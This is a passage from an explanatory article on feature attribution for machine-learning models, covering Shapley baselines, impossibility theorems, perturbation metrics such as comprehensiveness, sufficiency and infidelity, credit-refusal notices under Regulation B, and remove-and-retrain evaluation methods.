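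Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree when the features are independent of each other and generally differ when they are not, as Sarpong and Commey point out. The smallest example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, and its output is simply the first one. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common, so the average output is 0.5. Now explain the case where both are 1:

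- With a conditional baseline, learning that the second input is 1 reveals that the first must be 1 too, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If the first input arrives first, it gets that rise instead. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25.
- With a marginal baseline, the second input leaves the expected output at 0.5 whenever it arrives. It gets zero, and the first input gets 0.5.

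The conditional value therefore credits an input that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake for anyone explaining a model. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. Changing one input by hand leaves the others alone, so the absent features should keep their usual distribution. An auditor running a perturbation test also changes inputs by hand, so the marginal baseline is the natural match for that test, although the altered inputs may be unrealistic.

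Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that marginal and conditional values are both legitimate, the first being "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". They trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index as an input. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model did use. Crediting an unused feature would be a bad description of what the model computes, but it could alert an auditor to a model that recovers a protected characteristic from other columns.

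They compared the two versions on loans and on genes. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features, and set up to ten of them to the average, starting from the top. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the algebra. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is

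$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β is the feature's weight and μ its average. That is exactly how far the output falls when the feature is set to its average, so the test rewarded marginal values for predicting the very change that it made. (Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, which is what Chen and colleagues measured.)

Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread the credit across each group. But marginal values could also recover the genes well when the researchers trained a different linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore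 do better to change the model than the attribution method.

An attribution that is "true to the data" can also credit a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP gives credit to suppressor variables with either kind of baseline. A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome, but it helps the model cancel out noise in another feature. An expert would probably call it irrelevant and distrust the explanation, even though the model uses it.

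Auditors can't tell from the name SHAP which baseline an attribution uses. Janzing and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated those with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, but warns that the distribution it needs is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Günther and colleagues call the marginal form common and note that the popular software package uses it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another version that also credits a feature with its indirect effects through other features, which marginal values leave out. This version requires knowing how the features causally affect each other.

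### The impossibility theorem

The lender's two models and the curve show that attributions can fail to reveal how a model responds to change, even with the right baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties.

Completeness is the condition, which Lundberg and Lee also required, that the attributions account for the whole difference from the baseline score. Here that score is an average over the baseline distribution:

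$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[f(X')]$$

The theorem's linearity condition applies to models that are sums of one-feature functions. It requires each feature to get the same attribution that its function would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP with a marginal baseline have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models includes some that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. Its other assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region around the input that the user is asking about.

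Now suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides by some rule that looks only at the attributions. Call the rule's success rate on models where the output rises its sensitivity, and its success rate on models where it falls its specificity, each taken for the hardest model of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

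A user who tosses a coin gets a total of 1. A user who always answers "rises" also gets 1, because they are right about every rising model and wrong about every falling one.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. The curve above can serve as one model and the straight line g(x) = 0.2 + x/15 as the other. Both return 0.6 at x = 6 and 0.2 at the baseline, so both get an attribution of 0.4. But at x = 6 the curve is falling and the line is rising. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models the same way, so any gain on one comes with an equal loss on the other.

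For more features, the proof uses sums of one-feature functions. Linearity lets each feature be handled separately, and completeness then fixes its attribution:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\,[f_j(X'_j)]$$

Changing f_j far from the input changes the average on the right but not the model's behaviour near the input. One can therefore fix the behaviour near the input and adjust f_j elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

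This applies to several uses of attributions that Bilodeau and colleagues list: describing how a model behaves around one input, finding features that it shouldn't depend on, and recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision. A proof of this kind concerns the hardest models, which might never occur in practice, so they also ran experiments with trained models on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were often little better than guessing in those experiments too.

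### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that the attributions themselves are wrong. In the example, 0.4 is the correct share for both models, but it is a mistake to infer a slope from it. The method still works for someone who only wants to divide the difference from the baseline among the features.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Dividing the attribution β(x − μ) by x − μ recovers that slope, provided that x isn't exactly average. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attributions alone. A user who also knows that the lender's model is additive can read the effect of removing the postcode from its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues left SHAP with a conditional baseline for later work, and plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete.

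But plain gradients have a similar problem. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output at that point left possible. Gradients fail even this weak requirement when the model can be any differentiable function. A straight line with tiny ripples added can have any slope at a given point, so the gradient there gives no information about the overall trend. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

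The same paper proves that marginal SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. They are also uninformative for additive models built from unlimited-depth trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in those models. A feature's contribution at one point can be correct without indicating its contribution at a nearby point. Real trees have limited depth, so their SHAP values are informative, but informativeness is too weak a standard to make them useful for any particular decision.

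*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models can then rely on different collinear features. If a lender retrains its model and the top features change order, the model may now rely on different features even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

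### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. To learn whether raising x from 6 lowers the output, an auditor can run the model at 6 and 6.5 and compare the outputs, 0.6 and 0.5. To learn what the postcode flag does for the applicant, the auditor can remove it and run the model once more. The answer, 0.20, doesn't depend on how anyone divides an interaction.

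Questions about a whole region need more runs, because the model has to be tried on many combinations of feature values. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee for this approach requires about 20,000 evaluations for ten features, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. Attribution can take about as many evaluations for ten features, since exact Shapley values need the score for 1,024 subsets, and averaging each over a background of just 20 applicants takes 20,480 evaluations. For an image with thousands of pixels, searching the whole region is infeasible, so the auditor has to ask a narrower question.

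A direct query also shows only what happens at the points tested. Günther and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She plans to save the rest over two years. She assumes that a larger balance would also work and that being two years older won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false even though the answer she received was true. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders state the range within which the advice holds. In one example from a German credit dataset, the advice to save 100 marks stays valid for any higher amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

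One check for the doctor with the heart disease model combines attributions with direct queries to the model. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, changes each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and records the largest and smallest change in the prediction. These form a band around the plot of SHAP values. If the band is narrow, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction responds to age among similar patients. If it is wide, the doctor should ignore the plot's slope.

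Attributions are still useful for suggesting which features to query first when a model has 4,000 of them. They will miss some, such as x at 8 on the curve, so an auditor worried about a particular feature should query it whatever its rank. For the lender, that means rerunning the model without the postcode flag for every applicant who has the flag, even where its attribution is small.

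## How perturbation tests are run and scored

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) identified 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for scoring explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Auditors differ more in how they score perturbation tests than in how they run them.

### The procedure

1. State the prediction. Write down which features the explanation singles out, whether changing them should raise or lower the score, and by how much if the attribution implies a size.
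2. Choose the change. Decide what will replace the features' values, using the same baseline as the attribution.
3. Apply the change, leave the rest of the input alone and run the model again. With a classifier, follow the score of the class it originally predicted, even if another class now scores higher.
4. Apply a matched control, which is the same kind and size of change made to features that the explanation does not single out.
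5. Compare the observed change with the prediction and with the control.
6. Repeat over many cases and report the spread as well as the average.

The auditor should settle the first two steps before seeing any results, because trying several changes and reporting only the best result can make a poor explanation look good.

A large change in the model's score is hard to interpret without a matched control. Suppose a saliency map marks 5 per cent of a photograph, and painting that area grey lowers the score by 0.40. If painting other areas of the same size lowers it by 0.35 on average, most of the drop comes from painting any area of that size grey, and only 0.05 comes from the choice of area.

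The control has to match in kind as well as size. Deleting ten nouns usually damages a text more than deleting ten articles, so if an explanation picks out nouns, the control should delete other nouns. Using several controls also helps. If the selected features matter no more than the rest, there is a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5 per cent, that removing them lowers the score more than all of 20 random controls.

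Two published scores come close to this design. As Shanklin and colleagues describe them, one adds random noise to the top features and measures how far the prediction moves, and the other does the same to all the remaining features. The two tests don't change the same number of features. With 20 features and k = 5, the first changes five and the second changes 15. Neither score measures the direction in which the prediction moves, so an explanation can score well even if it has the sign of every feature wrong.

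For the lender's applicant, resetting the missed payment lowers the score by 0.30, as its attribution implies. As a control, resetting the postcode flag, which is not among the top two features, lowers it by 0.20. The missed payment therefore matters more, but the model also depends a good deal on the postcode flag, which the credit officer never sees.

Averages over many cases can also mislead. If 40 per cent of the applicants with a flagged postcode have high card use, removing the flag lowers scores by 0.08 on average, but no individual score falls by that amount.

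### Removing the top features, or keeping only them

Let R be the set of features that an explanation selects. Write x with a superscript \R for the input with those features removed, and x with a superscript R for the input with only those features kept. The two most common scores for a selected set are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

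High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction depended on the selected features. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that those features nearly reproduce the score by themselves. With k = 2 there are three possible selections for the applicant:

| Selected features | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
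| D and U | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| D and P | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| U and P | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The missed payment (D) and high card use (U) are the best pair on both scores, and they have the two largest Shapley values. Their sufficiency of 0.20 is the drop in the model's output when only those two features are kept. This equals the comprehensiveness of the postcode flag (P) alone, because keeping only D and U is the same as removing P.

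An explanation that selects every feature gets a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a perfect sufficiency of zero, but it doesn't show which features mattered. Comparisons are therefore fair only between selections of the same size. "ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models", which introduced these scores for text, also averages them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

Removing features with opposite effects together can also hide their influence. If one of the top two features raises the score by 0.30 and the other lowers it by 0.30, removing both may leave the score unchanged. Comprehensiveness is then zero even though the model relies on both features. An auditor who ranks features by size regardless of sign should test those that raise the score separately from those that lower it.

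### Deletion and insertion curves

Curves avoid having to choose k. Rank the features from the largest attribution to the smallest and let S with subscript k be the top k. The deletion curve shows the score as the auditor removes them in that order, and the insertion curve shows it as the auditor adds them to an empty input:

$$\text{deletion}(k)=s(x^{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{insertion}(k)=s(x^{S_k})$$

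The usual summary is the area under the curve. For d features and a curve c, it is

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{c(k-1)+c(k)}{2}$$

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, for a small area, and the insertion curve rise early, for a large one. For the applicant, the Shapley values give the order D, U, P:

| Features removed or added | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
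| None | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D and U | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D, U and P | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Area** | **0.30** | **0.43** |

The reverse order, P, U, D, is worse on both measures, with a deletion area of 0.43 and an insertion area of 0.30. Moving card use ahead of the missed payment in the original order does not change the deletion area, because removing either one first lowers the model's output by 0.30. The insertion area falls to 0.37, because adding card use to an empty input raises the output by only 0.10.

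Papers use "deletion curve" both for removing the most important features first and for removing the least important first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) removes the least important first. For the applicant, that gives 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which is the insertion curve in reverse. When both curves use the same baseline, this kind of deletion adds no information. In practice the baselines usually differ, since image researchers tend to replace deleted pixels with zero and start insertion from a blurred copy.

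An image can have tens of thousands of pixels, too many to rerun the model after changing each one. Møller and colleagues estimate the area under the curve from randomly chosen points on it and prove a bound on the error. By this bound, if scores lie between 0 and 1, 185 points are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the image.

They also train a second network to produce attributions that maximise the insertion area. A large insertion area is then weak evidence for those attributions, just as expert agreement is weak evidence once a developer has trained for it. Their more useful finding is that the attributions also do well on measures the network was not trained for, including how little the attributions change when the input changes slightly.

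### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the curves use only the selection or order of the features. Infidelity also tests the numbers:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The auditor draws a change, I, from a distribution of their choice and subtracts it from the input. The product of φ and I is the fall in the score that the attributions imply. Here, resetting a feature from 1 to 0 makes its entry in I equal to 1, so the implied fall is the sum of the reset features' attributions. For a feature such as income, the auditor must first divide the Shapley value by the feature's distance from the baseline, because the formula would otherwise multiply that value by a change of thousands of dollars.

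Suppose the auditor resets one feature at a time, with equal weight on each. The Shapley values imply falls of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, while the actual falls are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The errors are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, so infidelity is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. Here is how that compares with three other explanations of the same prediction:

| Attributions for D, U and P | Top two | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
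|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 (Shapley values) | D, U | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0067 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 (reset effects) | D, U | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0 (postcode left out) | D, U | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0150 |
| 0, 0.10, 0.50 (postcode first) | P, U | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0733 |

Infidelity detects the explanation that wrongly gives the postcode a score of zero, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot, because that explanation has the same top two features as the Shapley values.

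But infidelity depends on which changes the auditor tries. Reset effects are perfect in the table because they measure the effect of resetting one feature at a time, and the test makes only those changes. If the auditor instead gives equal weight to all seven ways of resetting one, two or three features, the Shapley values score 0.0057 and the reset effects 0.0114. The ranking reverses, even though neither the model nor the explanations changed.

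A related score, faithfulness correlation, measures only whether larger attributions go with larger falls. For the Shapley values and single resets, the correlation is 0.87. Multiplying all the attributions by ten would not change the correlation but would make the infidelity score much worse.

### Redundant features

Rankings can also reverse when two features carry the same information. Take a model with three features, all equal to 1:

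$$s=0.1+0.5\max(A,B)+0.2C$$

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.3, plus 0.5 if feature A, feature B or both are present. With both present, the score is 0.8. Removing only one of them leaves it at 0.8, because the other still provides the 0.5. Removing both lowers the score to 0.3. A classifier may score a film review that calls the plot both "dreadful" and "awful" in this way if it needs only one of the words.

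An auditor who removes one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses only C. Infidelity computed over single removals also favors this conclusion. The attributions 0, 0 and 0.20 get a perfect score of 0, while the Shapley values 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 get a worse score of 0.042.

Removing features in pairs exposes the redundancy, but ten features make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, and removing pairs still misses any information that three features share. Removing whole groups of related features is more practical. Adding single features to the baseline also works here, since either A or B raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, but it misses features that matter only in combination. Adding the postcode flag alone to the lender's baseline does not change the score, because the flag matters only when card use is high.

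Now compare an explanation that selects A with one that selects C:

| Selected feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 |

C scores higher than A on comprehensiveness but lower on sufficiency. Removing A does not change the model's score because B is still present, but A alone produces most of the full score. C is the only feature whose removal changes the score, yet C alone produces little of it.

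Curves don't resolve the conflict:

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| C, A, B | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A, C, B | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The order A, C, B is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. B duplicates A and adds nothing once A has been inserted, so insertion rewards leaving B until last. In deletion, the score falls by 0.5 only when both A and B are gone, so the test rewards removing them one after the other.

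Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which three scores each choose a different winner. Their model has four features and a score of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three sets of attributions with k = 2:

| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

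The attributions with a perfect infidelity score rank last on the other two scores. An auditor who reported only one score could recommend any of the three sets of attributions, depending on the score chosen.

### Three choices in every test

The same paper traces these disagreements to three choices. A test fixes which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores in this form. Six of them look like this:

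| Score | Comparisons | Favourable response | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A chosen distribution of changes | The score changes by the implied amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size, reset | Bigger attributions go with bigger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large fall | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Little or no fall | One comparison |
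| Average fall along the deletion curve | Top features removed in order | An early fall | Average |
| Insertion area | Top features restored in order | A high score early on | Average |

Comprehensiveness and the average fall along the deletion curve both give an explanation a higher score when removing its top features lowers the model's output more. They differ only in the comparisons used to calculate the score. The framework covers tests that alter the input to a fixed model, but not tests that retrain the model.

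Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why scores might disagree: researchers could have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness and privacy; they could make one shared idea precise in different ways; or they could measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. The paper argues for the second. All eight scores are based on how the model's output responds, but they rest on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. The right score therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for.

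### The reasons for refusing credit

The paper uses the refusal notices that US lenders send under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, to show how an explanation's use can determine whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must give accurate reasons even when the reason is a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, whose link to creditworthiness the applicant may not see. In this respect, the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

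The interpretation does not require lenders to use a particular method of choosing reasons. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and naming more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, and pick the largest shortfalls. This is easy with a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. It is much less clear how to do this for a model with an interaction term, such as the lender's 0.20UP, because the points belong to two factors jointly.

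Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest values in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a perturbation test. The test resets groups of factors to the reference applicant's values. For each group, it records the fall in the score and the fraction of the notice's factors that the group contains, then correlates the two across groups. A group's weight depends on its size. With four factors, for example, each group of one or three counts twice as much as each group of two.

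One of the choices in this test is the reference applicant, and the paper finds good reasons to pick one close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. The CFPB's example also uses people who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

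The way Shapley values treat interactions is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems that raise the model's score, which is measured in log-odds, a rescaled probability. A short credit history and high card use add 4 together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either problem in the notice. If the card-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

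Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about this applicant too:

| The notice names | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and short history | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history and high card use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The sufficiency test supports the bank's notice. A notice that pairs the missed payments with either the short history or the high card use scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the two pairings tie. Comprehensiveness is closer to the purpose of a notice meant to show applicants which problems are most worth fixing.

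Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by what happens when the lender resets each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, resetting one changes nothing and the notice would mention neither, as with A and B. The paper identifies what a lender would have to justify but offers no rule for interactions.

The duty to give accurate reasons remained in force in late 2026, although other parts of Regulation B had changed. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation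 B Overhaul*. None of these changes concerns the notices in which lenders give their reasons. A separate rule in May dropped "denial-reason data", but only from what lenders report about small-business loans.

Two organisations sued over the April rule on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit challenges those three changes. Its outcome should therefore not affect the notices either. With the effects test removed, an applicant cannot use Regulation B to challenge a feature like the postcode flag merely because it falls more heavily on one racial group, but the lender must still name the flag if it was a principal reason.

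*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. This would help the applicant with the wrong card-use figure, whichever reasons the notice named, but it would not show which entries mattered most.

### Whether disagreement makes the metrics unreliable

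Other researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreement. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to metrics for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Researchers studying models of networks, such as molecules or social ties, have questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for such models. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks give incompatible answers about which attribution method is most faithful.

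Metrics may disagree because some of them measure the same quantity badly, or because they measure different quantities, in which case they would disagree even with perfect measurement. The model with features A, B and C is an example of the second case. Its formula is known and it has no random error, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank A and C in opposite orders. A low correlation between two metrics is therefore not enough to show that either is unreliable. It does show that an auditor cannot substitute one for the other, and that a claim that a method is "the most faithful" is incomplete without the name of the metric.

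A metric that suits the context can still be unreliable. Comprehensiveness may suit an audit's purpose, for example, but black pixels may be a poor way to remove part of a scan. An auditor can check reliability more directly by varying things that should not matter. They can recompute one metric on a fresh sample of cases, with new random noise, or with another baseline that suits the purpose equally well. If the ranking of two explanations changes, the metric is too unreliable to choose between them. This check is consistent with the view of Shanklin and colleagues, who accept that the choice of baseline is sometimes part of what the explanation claims and sometimes only a source of error. Another check, which they attribute to Chan and colleagues (2022), is to count how often a metric scores faithful explanations above random ones.

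Leaving the choice of metric to context also gives an advantage to whoever chooses. A lender with four metrics can pick the one that favours the notice it already sends, then easily justify the choice by context afterwards. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices and the reasons for them. That helps, but a reader still needs to know that the auditor made the choices before running the tests. Where the purpose doesn't favour one metric, the auditor can report the ranking under each. Averaging the metrics would hide the disagreement and produce a number with no clear meaning, since infidelity is in squared units and the others are not.

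## When the perturbed input misleads the test

Every perturbation test runs the model on an artificial input. This is fine when the auditor removes the lender's postcode flag, because people with high card use, a missed payment and an ordinary postcode do apply for loans. But an auditor who paints part of a photograph grey, or gives a 20-year-old applicant 30 years of employment, creates an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because the changed feature mattered or because the input is strange, and the auditor can't tell which from the fall alone.

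Impossible applicants are easy to create by accident. A marginal baseline replaces a feature with values from other real applicants, and some of them have worked for 30 years. Suppose nobody in the training data started work before 16, and take two models of default risk, where A is age and E is years of employment:

$$f_1=0.50-0.01E$$

$$f_2=0.50-0.01E+0.40\cdot\mathbf{1}[E>A-16]$$

The last term of the second model is 0.40 for anyone who would have started work before 16, and zero for everyone else. No applicant in the data started that early, so the two models agree on all of them, including a 20-year-old with two years of employment, who gets 0.48 from both. When the test changes the two years to 30, the first model returns 0.20 and the second 0.60. The test therefore shows a long work history lowering the risk in the first model and raising it in the second. Both models fit the training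 data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

The effect can be very large with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with a constant colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53 per cent. If the new networks' accuracy is a fair guide to how much information was left, lost information explains about 13 points of the 76-point fall.

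Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the objection but disagree with this way of putting it. They argue that when one trained model's score falls, the cause is unambiguously the auditor's replacement of some features. They are concerned that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on things nobody expects an explanation to report, such as the random numbers that training started from. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words, and an auditor removes the word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every test then uses the model's score for the mask symbol, which never appeared in training.

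This version of the objection is better because we can also use it to tell when a strange input is fine. A grey patch is a suitable way to test how a model will react to a grey sticker on a road sign, but not to find out what the model learned from its data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. They computed attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the result. Flat patches are then a normal part of the training data. If accuracy drops further than it does when random pixels are replaced, the attribution has identified pixels that carried information.

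Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. All three had appeared to work when the model wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy versions of an attribution map, did far better than random.

The obvious weakness is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely used the removed pixels too. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how the two models can come apart. Each case has 16 features, built like this:

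$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends only on z, and a is zero for 12 of the features, so only four carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 useless features first, which is the order the worst possible ranking would give. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly identifies the ranking as bad.

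But all 16 features share the noise η, and the original model can use the other 12 to cancel it out of the four informative ones. The 12 are suppressors, like those described earlier. Removing them worsens the original model's performance because it relies on them. The retrained model doesn't need them because four features are enough to separate z from η. ROAR correctly indicates that the 12 features carry no information about the label, but wrongly implies that the original model doesn't use them.

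ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model, can mislead an auditor looking for shortcuts. For example, if an X-ray model reads a hospital tag instead of the knee joint, a faithful map will mark the tag. When the tag is removed from every image, a new network may learn to use the joint and lose little accuracy, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR also needs a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of one patient's scan.

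### Hiding the shape of the gap

Retraining can also mislead the test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so blanking out the marked pixels leaves a flat patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the position of that patch to answer correctly. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the good attribution look useless.

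To find out how much this matters on ordinary pictures, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On small photographs in ten classes it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one attribution method, against 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For class C, mask M and filled-in image x′:

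$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side is the information available to a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled-in image. If the removed pixels are filled with a flat colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information leaked by the mask's shape. If the filling conceals the mask, the last two terms nearly cancel.

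Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those that share a side and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. It solves for all the missing pixels together and adds a little noise. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with flat filling and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

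The filling changed the ranking of the methods. Among four versions of integrated gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found. The images and networks were also different, so this doesn't settle which order is right. But SmoothGrad's masks were the ones that revealed the class almost 80 per cent of the time, so leakage may partly explain its poor result under ROAR.

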